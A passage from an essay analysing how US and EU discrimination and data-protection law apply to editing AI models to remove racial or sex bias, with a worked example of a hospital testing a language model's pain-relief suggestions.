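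A developer could close a racial gap in a lending model by setting every applicant's position along the race direction to the midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did with job applicants. The same operation applies to everyone, and the lender does not need to know anyone's race. If the lender instead added five points to each Black applicant's score, it would treat otherwise identical applicants differently because of race, which both legal systems normally forbid.

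US law is explicit about adjustments of the second kind. A 1991 statute bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Lenders may not consider either trait when they assess an applicant, and they mostly may not ask about these traits except for home loans and certain self-tests.

The timing of a correction can also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better, but it said an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. By analogy, a developer who edits a model before anyone uses it is in a stronger legal position than one who changes it after seeing how it ranked real applicants.

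A critic could reply that the midpoint edit is also race-based, because the developer chose it for its effect on racial groups. The edit would also lower the chances of Black and female candidates, because most of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favoured them. But leaving such a gap alone carries legal risk too, because in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination at work.

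In April 2025 an executive order also told US agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. This reduces federal pressure to correct unintended gaps, but private claims and state laws remain. For a US developer, the safest correction is probably one that stops the model from using race when it makes a decision.

EU law leaves more room for "positive action", meaning measures that compensate for disadvantage, but it does not allow automatic preference. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that always promoted the woman when two candidates were equally qualified. Accurate statistics are not a general defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different prices for men and women based on real differences in risk.

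A lender can usually ignore race and sex, but sex, and sometimes ancestry, can affect what a patient needs. Direct discrimination in EU law requires people to be in comparable situations, and two patients with different risks may not be. An edit that removes sex from every medical prediction could also harm one sex more than the other, and so become indirect discrimination. Whether an edit is lawful in medicine therefore depends on the task.

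Steering an image generator raises much less legal difficulty. Xiang separates allocative harm, where people lose opportunities or resources, from representational harm, where a depiction is inaccurate or stereotyped. She cites a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 3% of the generated judges but 34% of real US judges, and notes that US discrimination law offers no direct protection against representational harm. This gap also protects developers who correct the bias, because picking an invented judge's gender at random doesn't deprive a real candidate of a job.

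The legal risk from a generated picture can depend on how it is used. US housing law forbids advertisements that indicate a racial preference, and an appeals court has accepted that pictures showing only White people can indicate such a preference. A landlord whose brochure shows only generated pictures of White tenants could therefore have a legal problem that the generator's developer does not.

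The AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) similarly distinguishes between uses. Organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights, while generated images mainly need a mark that identifies them as artificial.

### How a hospital could test a model

Suppose a public hospital in the EU wants to know whether a language model relies on race when it suggests pain relief. The old exception covered the hospital only if it was the system's provider, but Article 4a also covers a hospital that uses someone else's system.

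1. **Start with invented patients.** Staff write pairs of notes that differ only in the stated race and compare the model's suggestions. They can also use these notes to train a probe. No real patient is involved, so the GDPR's restrictions do not apply.
2. **Change the stated race in real notes.** This uses health data, so the hospital needs an exception, but it does not need to know any patient's actual race.
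3. **Use patients' actual race only if necessary.** Changing one word does not test for indirect clues, such as a language or a country of birth. Many European hospitals do not record race, so this one might have to ask patients. Guessing from their names would add errors and still produce special category data.
4. **Correct the model and test it again.** The hospital applies the same edit or instruction to every patient, then checks the quality of the suggestions for each group before doctors use them.

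The "strictly necessary" requirement should also limit how many notes the hospital uses. If changing the stated race alters 5% of suggestions in a sample of 500 notes, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 1 percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. With 50,000 notes, the range would narrow to 4.8% to 5.2%. That extra precision would be unlikely to change the hospital's decision, so the larger sample would be difficult to justify unless the hospital needed to study small groups.

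Before step 2, the hospital should carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the Data Protection Commission defines as an assessment of processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. If the system is on the AI Act's high-risk list, the hospital will later need a fundamental rights assessment too, and the European Parliament and Council now let it reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

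Condition (d) favours running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, because sending labelled notes to a commercial chatbot would give another party access to them. Running the model locally also gives researchers access to its activations, which probes and ablation require. When the work ends, the hospital deletes the labels and the stored activations. If the developer releases a new version, the hospital has to repeat the test and may need fresh data.

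The edit in step 4 may fail, as ablation mostly did in Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tests, so the hospital should also try instructing the model. If neither works, the hospital can stop using the model for pain relief. Giving every Black patient a stronger recommendation would narrow the average gap, but some patients would receive too much medication because of their race.

A US hospital would find the data easier to obtain. It usually records race already, and federal privacy law lets it use patient records to assess the quality of care without asking for consent. A federal rule that took effect in May 2025 also required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Correcting bias is legally harder than obtaining the data, because federal law bars the hospital from treating individual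 patients differently by race.
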